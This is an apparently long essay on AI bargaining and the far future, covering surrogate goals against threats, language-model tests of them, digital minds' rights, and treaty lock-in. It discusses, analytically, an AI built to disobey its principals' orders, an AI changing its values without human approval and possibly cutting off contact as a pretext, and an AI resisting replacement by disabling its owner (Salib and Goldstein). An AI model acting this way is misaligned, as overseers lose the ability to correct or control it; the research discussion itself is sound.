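The monument-builders will find the surrogate goal harder to believe in if the AI obeys the utilitarians. When the monument-builders threaten to make spheres, the utilitarians will want to tell their AI to ignore the threat, because the spheres hurt nobody and refusing the demand would save four galaxies. The monument-builders can foresee this, so the AI must disobey such orders, just as a treaty-keeping AI must refuse orders to break the treaty. The AI might also want to drop the new goal itself, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Baumann thinks it would have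 to commit to making no further changes.

A threatener who believes the AI will respond to threats against the token still needs a reason to prefer it. If the AI reacts identically to both threats, the threatener is indifferent and may choose the animals. The AI could yield slightly less often to threats against the animals, but anyone who didn't know about the spheres would then carry out more of those threats. A token that the threatener would lose slightly less by attacking avoids this problem, provided the AI knows how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much each threat would damage its reputation or provoke others. Some threateners may then lose less by carrying out the real threat. A threatener who enjoys hurting animals has no reason to switch to the token.

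Third parties add another complication. If several groups care about animals and only the utilitarians care about spheres, a threat against the animals puts pressure on all of them. The groups could adopt the same token, but a threat meant for one would then also put pressure on others who cared less about the original harm. Baumann proposes that groups with similar goals choose similar tokens, but he doesn't know how they would coordinate or whether each would have a reason to cheat.

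### Whether safer conflict leads to more of it

Threats against a token may be more attractive than threats against the real thing, for instance because making a platinum sphere is legal and killing someone is not. In the example, the utilitarians lose 8.6 galaxies per threat against the real thing and 3.6 per threat against the token, so the surrogate goal helps them unless it makes threats more than 2.4 times as common.

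Reducing what a threatener loses by carrying out a threat can overcome its doubts, but it could also make threats more attractive. If the threatener would lose five galaxies, demanding four is worthwhile only when the chance of getting them is above 56 percent. If it would lose three-quarters of a galaxy, a 16 percent chance is enough. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to leave threats exactly as attractive as before. If threats became less attractive, threateners might punish the change by attacking the original goal.

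Renegotiation creates a similar temptation. If failed talks lead to a lottery instead of a war, the monument-builders may hold out for nine galaxies. The utilitarians will foresee this and may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two ways for a party to reassure them. It could make the same demand whether or not the other side joins the scheme. Or it could meet a stricter standard and demand only what it would have demanded had it known the other side would not join. An AI might demand 60 percent of everyone because it expects most rivals to have agreed to safer conflict, when it would otherwise have asked for 50. That meets the first standard but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter standard is necessary.

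Even a perfect surrogate goal doesn't reduce what the victim hands over. If the utilitarians refused only one time in a thousand, a surrogate goal would lower their expected loss from about 4.05 galaxies to 4.00, and the monument-builders would gain almost as much from extortion as before. The benefit is greatest where refusals are common or the threatened harm is extreme. In the worst case calculated earlier, executed threats that used 1 percent of all resources cancelled the whole value of the future. If those threats all fell on harmless tokens instead, 99 percent of the value would survive. The threatener could still use its winnings to make larger threats, or to threaten people who have no surrogate goal.

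### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues used their 101 threat scenarios to test whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal, in this case by responding to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. A model that gives in three times out of ten when a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising should also give in three times out of ten when the rival threatens to burn $100.

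Explaining the idea and telling the model to follow it worked poorly. Two other methods came much closer to the intended behavior. One trained the model further on examples in which it answered threats against the token as it had answered real threats. The other split the job into three requests. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat against the token. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

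The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone's money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Further training changed them by about 9, and simple instructions by more than 10 if the model couldn't reason step by step first. Simple instructions also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard benchmarks, apparently because it refused more questions, but they didn't affect GPT-4's scores.

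Newer models may follow a plain instruction better. The tests covered only the victim's behaviour. They didn't include a threatener who could choose between the token and the real target, and the victim could only give in or refuse. A business facing hostile advertising could also run its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. Hiding the token from the model that decides may also become harder once an agent remembers all its dealings.

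### Choices that could rule these improvements out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. The Center on Long-Term Risk published his research agenda in April 2026. The agenda includes tests of whether models suggest such improvements when they are clearly advisable, can recognise one from a definition, and can identify which questions experts still dispute. The center wants to share examples of failures with safety teams at AI companies and to see whether better background material corrects them. It is also building a benchmark to find out which parts of this research AIs can do reliably.

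The Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a first short report on its tests by mid-2026 and planned a four-week course for August to recruit researchers, because few people were working on the agenda. Its plans for 2027 are provisional and await expert feedback, according to its *Research* page. One of its 2026 posts discusses three reasons a party might refuse a safe improvement: taking part may encourage others to demand more, refusing may signal toughness, and the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

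It may matter most whether an AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after it settles its bargaining policy. If it adopts the goal first, it has something to lose from threats against that goal when it chooses its demands. If it sets its demands first, it has nothing to lose from such threats at that point, and its rivals may not accept the arrangement. So if a company lets its AI make binding promises now and adds a surrogate goal later, the goal might not work.

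Sensible safety rules could also block surrogate goals. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve a change, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse. He suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. He thinks this exception would add very little risk, but a disobedient AI could use it as a pretext, and its developers would have to be sure that it couldn't cut off contact on purpose.

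## Beings with no bargaining power

A surrogate goal would spare the animals that the monument-builders threaten to hurt, but only because the utilitarians care about animals. Beings outside a negotiation can also be harmed without anyone threatening them. Suppose the monument-builders own a galaxy whose planets are good for farming, and the homesteaders own one better suited to shrines. They swap, and the homesteaders cover their new planets with crowded poultry sheds.

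Both groups gain, and if no other party minds, the swap is a Pareto improvement. The hens aren't parties, but if they can suffer, they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally whether or not they can bargain. A deal can be a Pareto improvement however badly it treats such beings. Two groups could each gain the value of a single planet from a deal that gives trillions of animals miserable lives. If AI makes negotiation easier and contracts stronger, there will be more deals of this kind as well as more good ones.

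### Who can't sign

Wronged groups have often won better treatment by protesting and striking. Forethought points out that chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that have experiences) might never try, because their makers could design them not to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that is still bad. Future people can't ask for anything either. Many moral views also count it as a loss if a happy person never comes to exist, and that person can't complain.

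Some people who can bargain now may lose that power. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how cheap copying of digital minds could push wages down towards the cost of running one, which may be too little for a human to live on. Strikes would then put no pressure on employers. If AI also did the work of soldiers and police, a government would have less to fear from a revolt, and its citizens' votes would count only as long as it chose to honour them.

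### Morality as a bargain

Philosophers have long raised the same objection to theories that base morality on agreement. The best-known modern one, David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tries to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* summarizes the argument. Cooperation is often a Prisoner's Dilemma, but someone who becomes disposed to keep agreements with others who do the same can win their trust, and so does better than a cheat. Moral rules are the rules such people would agree to in a bargain.

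Gauthier's bargainers choose the deal that minimizes the largest concession any party makes, measured as a fraction of what that party could have gained. For two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

A being that can neither help nor hinder the others has no place in this bargain, because they would gain nothing in return for any concession to it. Gauthier accepted this and placed animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, finds that other leading contractarians, including Hobbes, confirm such consequences explicitly or implicitly.

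Gauthier bars people from entering the bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off, but his reason for this rule doesn't extend to the hens. He needs the rule because people who start from an unjust position won't keep the agreement, and nobody depends on the hens to keep it.

Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) replies that contract theories confuse the people who write the rules with the beings the rules are for. If these can be different groups, trustees can negotiate for those who can't. Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997) gives a historical example of the problem. Mills argues that white people in effect agreed, sometimes explicitly, to rank their own lives above those of nonwhite people and exploit them, and that white people benefited from this agreement.

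Contractarians have proposed several ways to include those with no bargaining power. Lawrence Becker proposes an insurance scheme that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. This could appeal to people who fear that AI will make their labour worthless, since they don't yet know who will end up powerless. But it gives negotiators no similar reason to protect animals, since no negotiator risks becoming one. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on carers contribute by trusting them, because a climate of trust makes agreements easier for everyone to enforce. That contribution would be worth less if AI enforced agreements without trust.

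Animals might gain protection through someone who cares about them. In an example from the philosopher Andrew Cohen, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) concludes that a theory that bases duties on such agreements can require decent treatment for many animals. Julia Tanner objects that animals' standing then depends on what the bargainers happen to care about. Most hens, for example, have no one who would bargain for them as Bob does for Rosko.

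### What a caring minority can buy

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a caring minority could buy protection for digital minds, but whether it could depends on the price. Suppose the minority holds 1 percent of all resources, and everyone else runs digital workers who suffer. The minority could afford a reform that ends the suffering if it would cost the others 0.5 percent of all resources, but not if it would cost them 5 percent.

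Even the reform the minority can afford may take everything it has. Any price between 0.5 and 1 percent leaves both sides better off. If the sellers know that the minority wants nothing else as much, they can hold out for the full 1 percent, and the minority will have nothing left for the hens. The minority also has its own free-rider problem.

Even if the minority can't afford the whole reform, it could still protect some workers if it can buy the reform in pieces. Suppose half the workers would cost 0.5 percent to protect and the other half 4.5 percent. If owners charge only what the reform costs them, the minority can protect all of the first half and a ninth of the second, or about 56 percent of the workers. Owners may have to sell at close to that price, because a minority that can't afford to protect everyone can buy from the owners who charge least.

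Preventing suffering among digital workers may also require little sacrifice. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that it may be more practical to create digital minds that reach important goals without suffering than to spare humans or animals from suffering as they pursue such goals. A small minority who care about these workers could change a great deal if happy workers are nearly as productive as miserable ones, but could change very little if misery makes workers much more productive.

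Ord's worry about moral trade, that people will take up a harm in order to be paid to stop, applies here too. Suppose a farmer earns $300 a year from a cruel shed and will close it for $400 a year. His neighbour would lose $100 a year by running one. If the buyers can't tell the two apart, the neighbour can build a shed, let it be seen, and collect $400 a year for closing it. The buyers could pay only for sheds that existed before a certain date, but anyone who foresaw the date would build early. (Someone who cares nothing about the animals could also threaten to hurt them, as an earlier section explained.)

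Payment also treats the harm as something the owner had a right to cause. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it paid slaveholders £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

### Inside one owner's share

The caring minority at least has somebody to bargain with, but a treaty that divides space may forbid outsiders even to ask what happens across the border. Suppose that several powers, to avoid a war, guarantee an autocrat a tenth of the 10²² reachable stars. If a billion people eventually live around each of those stars, he will rule 10³⁰ people, none of whom were born when he signed. Every signatory prefers the treaty to war, but his subjects have to live with however he treats them.

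A ruler might do nothing terrible, but the usual checks on a tyrant would be missing, since he wouldn't need his subjects' work or their willingness to fight. Bostrom and Shulman note that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow and less dependent on the wider elite. They add that treaty bots could enforce tyranny as reliably as minority rights, because exact copies of a committed mind don't lose their commitment. A bot that kept foreign armies out would also keep out anyone who came to help the ruler's subjects.

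The other powers could demand protection for the inhabitants as part of the deal, but the possibility of war limits how much they can get. In the dispute over ten galaxies, the treaty is worth one galaxy more than war to each side, so the monument-builders would accept protections that made them lose up to one galaxy. If the utilitarians gave them a galaxy in return, the monument-builders would accept protections that took up to two. If the protections took more than that, at least one side would rather fight.

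One such protection is a right to leave, provided that some other power must take the emigrants in. This does little for minds built to be loyal, or for a mind locked in a private computer. A powerful AI might even create conscious beings within its own thoughts and mistreat them, which Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime". They think society needs to know what happens on any hardware that could house a mind, and suggest something like child-protection services. Such a service could use the same kind of AI inspector that might examine a rival's army. An autocrat would resist these inspections, but so would many harmless groups that value their privacy.

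### Guardians, prior rights and the power to own

A guardian could speak for beings who can't speak for themselves. A guardian with one vote among a hundred is weaker than the minority with 1 percent of resources, because the others can outvote the guardian without giving anything in return. A veto is stronger, but its value depends on what happens if talks fail (the disagreement point). If the sheds stay open without a deal, the hens' guardian gains nothing by refusing to sign. If nobody may build a shed until the guardian agrees, the homesteaders have to bargain.

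Choosing the guardian is also contentious. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists would both claim to represent wild animals but want opposite things for them.

If rights are fixed before bargaining begins, nobody has to bargain for them. They can protect the widest range of beings, including those with no guardian and nothing to sell. Bostrom and Shulman suggest such rules for digital minds. One is that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation, because its maker could engineer that approval. They also want a minimum share for people. The strongest version they consider plausible gives each person a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, or about ten million of the 10²² reachable stars, yet eight billion people would together receive less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the total.

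A guarantee that requires so little should be easy to agree on early, while few people know whether they will need it. The 5 percent reform is much harder to agree on. Including it in a list of rights doesn't reduce what it requires, and the list protects no one until the powerful parties accept it.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They don't assume that an AI shares its owner's goals. Under current law, AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, so in their model each side does best by trying to disable the other first.

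Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be switched off would not solve this. Humans can't credibly promise to respect such a right as AI grows more capable, and it benefits one side roughly as much as it harms the other. Contracts help because both sides gain from them. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and the prospect of many more such trades would make peace worth more than victory. A single contract to keep the peace wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein think that contract rights would also protect the welfare of AI systems better than a list of entitlements, because so little is known about what is good for an AI.

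Like Gauthier's theory, the proposal helps only beings with something to sell. It does nothing for hens, and little for a digital mind that its maker designed to want no pay. If AI does only what its owner wants, as the case for AI bargaining assumes, the owner would control any property the AI is given. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca on how owners could abuse this. Since AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could spread risky activities over many of them, each with hardly any assets, so anyone harmed would have little to claim.

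Others think personhood would make AI harder to control. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that it would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and that today's networks are unlikely to be conscious. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could give an AI a right to continued existence and still allow a mandatory off-switch in almost every case that matters for safety. Their argument covers switches that only suspend the system and save its state; permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

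### Why nobody can simply count heads

Equal votes for humans and digital minds would let a company decide an election, even though they might seem the fairest way to include everyone. If ten million people vote, the company could outvote them by making eleven million copies of a loyal digital mind the night before. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

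Copies would dilute welfare payments in the same way. A budget of $100 billion gives ten million people $10,000 each. If 990 million copies join them, everyone gets $100, which might keep a digital mind running for a year but wouldn't feed a human for long.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves should share their vote with the copies, or that creators should post a bond large enough to support the minds they create. They test these rules by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. For example, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit the number.

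Having copies share one vote works well when they are first made. Ten years later, though, a thousand copies may have lived different lives, and each still has only a thousandth of a vote. The rule also doesn't cover a company that builds new minds that all vote the same way but aren't copies of anyone. A related problem arises if guardians' votes depend on how many beings they represent. The homesteaders' farmers could then give the hens' guardian more power by breeding more hens, and the conservationists' guardian for an untouched galaxy may represent nobody and so have no vote.

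Dividing resources by welfare instead of by number of individuals could leave humans as the ones without a claim. Some digital minds might get far more well-being from the same resources than any human could, and a simple utilitarian would then give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which such minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing under this compromise, and ordinary people might still get 90 percent or more of what they want.

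This arrangement would be hard to sustain once humans are a tiny and slow minority. One proposed approach is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Those minds would consent to the arrangement because their makers had designed them to.

### Law and company policy in 2026

American legislators have mostly tried to settle the question against AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these efforts, counts bills in twelve states that would deny that AI can be conscious, bar it from legal personhood, or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Supporters want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and some also have religious reasons or worry about children's attachment to chatbots. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky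 lawmaker proposed a similar bill in September.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It recommends a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, and points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the evidence changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

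Some of these bills would block more than AI rights. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024, a state legislator responded with a bill that would deny legal status to all sorts of nonhuman things, including AI, weather and "astronomical objects". A law like that would prevent the conservationists from giving a galaxy legal standing.

AI companies disagree about whether AI systems could be moral patients. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude says the company isn't sure whether Claude is one. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, quotes it with alarm. His *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) argues that AI has no feelings, and that a system trained to think it might have rights could be impossible to control.

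Since 12 November, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. According to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on the models. Claude can enforce it by ending the conversation, which some versions have been able to do since August 2025. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) reports that the policy doesn't explicitly mention model welfare. The ban restricts Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic can withdraw it at any time.

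## Binding agreements and premature lock-in

Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude protects Claude only as long as the company chooses to keep it. An agreement that nobody can revoke has the opposite problem, because it locks in terms based on what the signatories believed when they signed. Rivals need promises that hold even after one side regrets them, but the mechanisms that make such promises binding could also keep a bad treaty in force for millions of years.

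### What can be locked in

Lock-in is a state in which values, rules or a division of resources persist for a very long time and are hard to change. MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), however, that society could also stay the same because people in power are able to change it but never want to. He prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which makes lock-in a matter of degree. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards.

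Suppose the four groups sign a treaty over their hundred galaxies and AI systems enforce it. If the treaty fixes only who owns what, the monument-builders can lose faith in their founder and use their galaxies for something else. If it fixes values, for instance by making each group build successors that share its present aims, the shrines will be built regardless of what anyone would otherwise have come to believe. The treaty could also fix a procedure, such as requiring the consent of three of the four groups for any change. That leaves the outcome open but favours whoever can most easily find two allies.

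Procedures can persist long after better ones are known. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that decades of research have produced much better methods than plurality voting, yet he knows of no major institution that has adopted the lessons to a significant degree. A new method shifts power, and those who would lose power can often block it.

### How AI could keep an agreement in force

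Past agreements weakened because their makers died and their successors wanted something else. MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant government could avoid this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. The government would train an AGI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and make all police and military robots obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original to check the working systems as they learned and changed, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two rival powers could do the same with a treaty if each could verify that the other's police and military AI would obey it.

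Exact copies make it easy to correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being damaged in any year. A single copy will probably be damaged within a century. With nine copies, a computer can compare them every year and repair any that differ from the majority. The original is lost only if five or more copies are damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 80 million per year if the failures are independent. Copying doesn't fix a flaw in the original or stop an attack that works on every copy at once.

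The owners need not age either. Forethought's essay imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers who choose to die could design their successors' preferences, and they would not need to surveil a population designed to like the regime. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, whatever evidence he later saw.

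Outside shocks might also become rarer. Once people have invented nearly everything they ever will, new technology will stop upsetting the balance of power. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owner can keep it indefinitely. A government that is secure for only ten years may be able to use them to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

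The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any member, and their values often change. Software can be copied for ever, but it "consistently rots". He thinks permanent values would need a single power to take over the world and hold it, and even that power would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may shape the very long run, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his own discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". But a treaty that failed after three centuries could still do lasting damage, because it might already have decided who launched the first probes.

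### From an efficient bargain to a mediocre future

The worry about AI bargaining rests on four premises.

1. Whatever makes a deal trustworthy also makes it hard to undo.
2. The parties will strike the most important deals early.
3. Whoever holds power at that point will not have reflected much on their values.
4. A bargain serves the values the parties have when they sign.

If these are true, the parties could make every available Pareto improvement and still fix a future that falls far short of near-best.

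The first premise is only partly true. For the utilitarians to trust the monument-builders, the monument-builders must be unable to leave the treaty on their own, but the two groups can still be free to leave it together. A clause that lets the parties change the terms by unanimous agreement weakens the promise very little, since each party can veto any change it dislikes. The clause does need protection from threats, perhaps through a long delay before any change takes effect. Keeping promises conflicts most with correcting mistakes when a correction would hurt someone. If three groups come to think that the treaty leaves too many galaxies empty, the conservationists will veto any reform, and they may have designed successors who will veto it forever.

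Physics and self-interest both support the second premise. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. Settlement could therefore begin soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The parties may also gain more by signing early, as a later calculation shows.

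As for the third, people often sell what they don't understand. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People with claims on space might do the same, and if human labour no longer earned anything, they could never buy them back.

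The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, but the homesteaders' example shows why it matters. They gave up twenty distant galaxies for the Milky Way, and by their own values they gained. Suppose that two centuries of reflection persuade their descendants that lives in distant galaxies matter as much as lives at home. Suppose also that the utilitarians have come to doubt that the simple pleasures they filled those twenty galaxies with are worth much, but the treaty specifies what to build there. Both sides are then bound by a deal that was efficient when they signed it but that neither would sign again. These two sides could at least agree to change it, if the treaty allows that.

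### Signing now or waiting

Suppose that, on some moral view, signing a permanent deal now would achieve 0.6 of the possible value. If the parties wait and reflect first, they will reach a deal worth 0.8, unless talks break down, in which case the future is worth nothing. If p is the chance of a breakdown, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − p) on average, so it is better than signing now as long as p is below 25 percent.

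The threshold depends on how bad a breakdown would be. If the parties would merely keep what they have, and that outcome was worth 0.4, waiting would be better as long as the risk of breakdown was below 50 percent. If a breakdown led to so many executed threats that the future was worth −0.8, the threshold would be 12.5 percent. It also depends on how much reflection would improve the outcome. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. If waiting would raise the value from 0.6 to only 0.65, the threshold would be about 8 percent.

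The risk also accumulates over the whole wait. A total risk of 25 percent allows about 0.29 percent a year if the wait lasts a century, and about a tenth of that if it lasts a thousand years. The delay itself loses almost nothing, so the question is mainly whether rivals can keep the peace for a long time without the binding agreement they are postponing.

### Gains that disappear with time

Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance only before a fire. Forethought's 2026 paper models the United States and China before an intelligence explosion. Without a deal, one country gains a decisive advantage and gets 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. Each country scores one point for every tenfold increase in its resources, so 10,000 units score 4 and one unit scores 0.

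At even odds, each side expects a score of 2, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 100 units. A deal can therefore satisfy both sides with 200 units, leaving a surplus of 9,800. As the odds become more uneven, the favourite demands more and the surplus shrinks.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

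An equal split is acceptable to both sides as long as neither side's chance of winning is above about 92 percent. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one side will be a 90 percent favourite, and nobody knows which. Waiting then reduces the surplus from 98 percent to 60. The paper proves more generally that waiting reduces the expected surplus, because rational parties can't predict which way the odds will move, and a move towards certainty loses more surplus than an equal move towards even odds gains. A side that is already ahead might prefer to hold out, but the other can offer it better terms to sign now.

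This result relies heavily on saturating preferences. With linear preferences, each side values an even chance of 10,000 units at about 5,000 units. Together they would demand the whole amount, so a deal would create no surplus unless the contest itself would destroy something. The result also requires a promise that holds even after one side discovers it could win. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. Forethought is unsure whether a deal of this size could be enforced, though it is more hopeful than not.

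An early deal can also make its terms depend on the results of later reflection. In one of the paper's examples, Ava and Ben each own 50 units of resources. There is a 10 percent chance that moral inquiry will vindicate a view on which resources do a hundred times more good, and Ava cares far more than Ben about that possibility. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the view is vindicated, in return for 6 of hers if it is not. His expected holdings rise slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while the good Ava expects to do nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. Such a deal needs a judge they both trust, perhaps a future AI that answers a question they have worded together. Because the deal moves resources towards people who act on whichever view the judge favours, a biased judge would lock in its own mistakes.

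### What happens if nobody signs

Refusing to sign binding agreements doesn't keep the future open, because competition could still steer it. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a lasting advantage for defence. If none of them holds, he thinks, the world will drift towards something almost nobody would have chosen. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance to there being no world government, a 50 percent chance to weak coordination if there is none, and a 40 percent chance to defence having no lasting advantage if both are true. They should then put the chance of such a future at 14 percent or more. Drift could also change what people value, so if they gained control later, they would choose according to values that competition had already altered.

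A defensive advantage would stop the drift, but it would also lock in the first division of space. MacAskill thinks the default is "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. Forethought's podcast has discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to shut rivals out of space. A country that could do this would have much less reason to share than it has today.

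Some binding agreements would keep larger decisions open. A temporary ban on settling other star systems, for example, would bind every power but leave the division of the galaxies undecided. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He would like a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, before anyone takes irreversible steps. He adds that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory" (*What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). The Crooked Timber post criticizes him for paying too little attention to individual conscience, which a permanent treaty could easily override.

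Hanson objects that a power strong enough to enforce reflection and limit competition could lock in its own values. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a safety measure does more harm than good. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make the world more uniform and authoritarian, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. The expected value would be 95 percent of that of a free and safe world with the government, and 99 percent without it. The government would be worthwhile only if the risk it removed were above 5 percent.

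A proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, faces a similar trade-off (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep using today's safe applications. Because the agreement would end on a condition instead of a date, somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. If every member can veto that judgement, the halt could last as long as the most cautious member wants, or as long as the member that gains most from it wants.

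### Agreements that people can correct

Expiry dates are an old remedy for lock-in. Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill suggests reauthorization clauses for any major new law or institution, especially on the rights of AI and the use of space. He adds that terms could be measured in computation instead of years, since fast digital minds might live through many generations in one human decade. Temporary terms can also make a deal possible. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began in the 1960s with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

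A treaty with an expiry date works badly when power is shifting. Suppose a treaty in the dispute over ten galaxies holds the split at six to four for fifty years and bans the fleet that would let the monument-builders demand more. The utilitarians know the ban will lapse, so they may attack before it does. The monument-builders can foresee that, so they may start building the fleet in secret. Forethought warns that a fixed-term agreement can unravel in this way. It helps to let only the division expire and keep the fleet ban in force during the new talks.

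Temporary institutions can also make themselves permanent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors such a project over other feasible ways of governing the transition to superintelligence, but raises the concern that it could concentrate power. If the project had a ten-year mandate and built the most capable AI in the world, its managers could use that AI to win an extension.

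Renegotiation by supermajority avoids the deadline. If each of four groups has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a good reform, all four accept it 66 percent of the time, and at least three accept it 95 percent of the time. With a hundred parties, unanimous consent is practically impossible, while approval by three-quarters is nearly certain. But three of the four groups could also vote to divide up the conservationists' galaxies. The conservationists would sign only if the treaty exempted their core holdings from the vote, and the other groups would want similar exemptions, which would limit what a supermajority could later correct.

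The parties could instead divide only part of space and keep the rest for later claimants, including people and digital minds who don't yet exist. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim, which would limit the damage from a foolish deal. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of a breakdown is 30 percent, so waiting is worth 0.56 and signing is worth 0.6. If the parties divide a tenth of space now, and this gives them enough security to halve the risk, they secure 0.06 and expect 0.61 from the rest, for a total of 0.67. If the partial deal didn't reduce the risk, its value would only be a weighted average of the values of signing and waiting. Someone would also have to guard the reserve by monitoring every launch.

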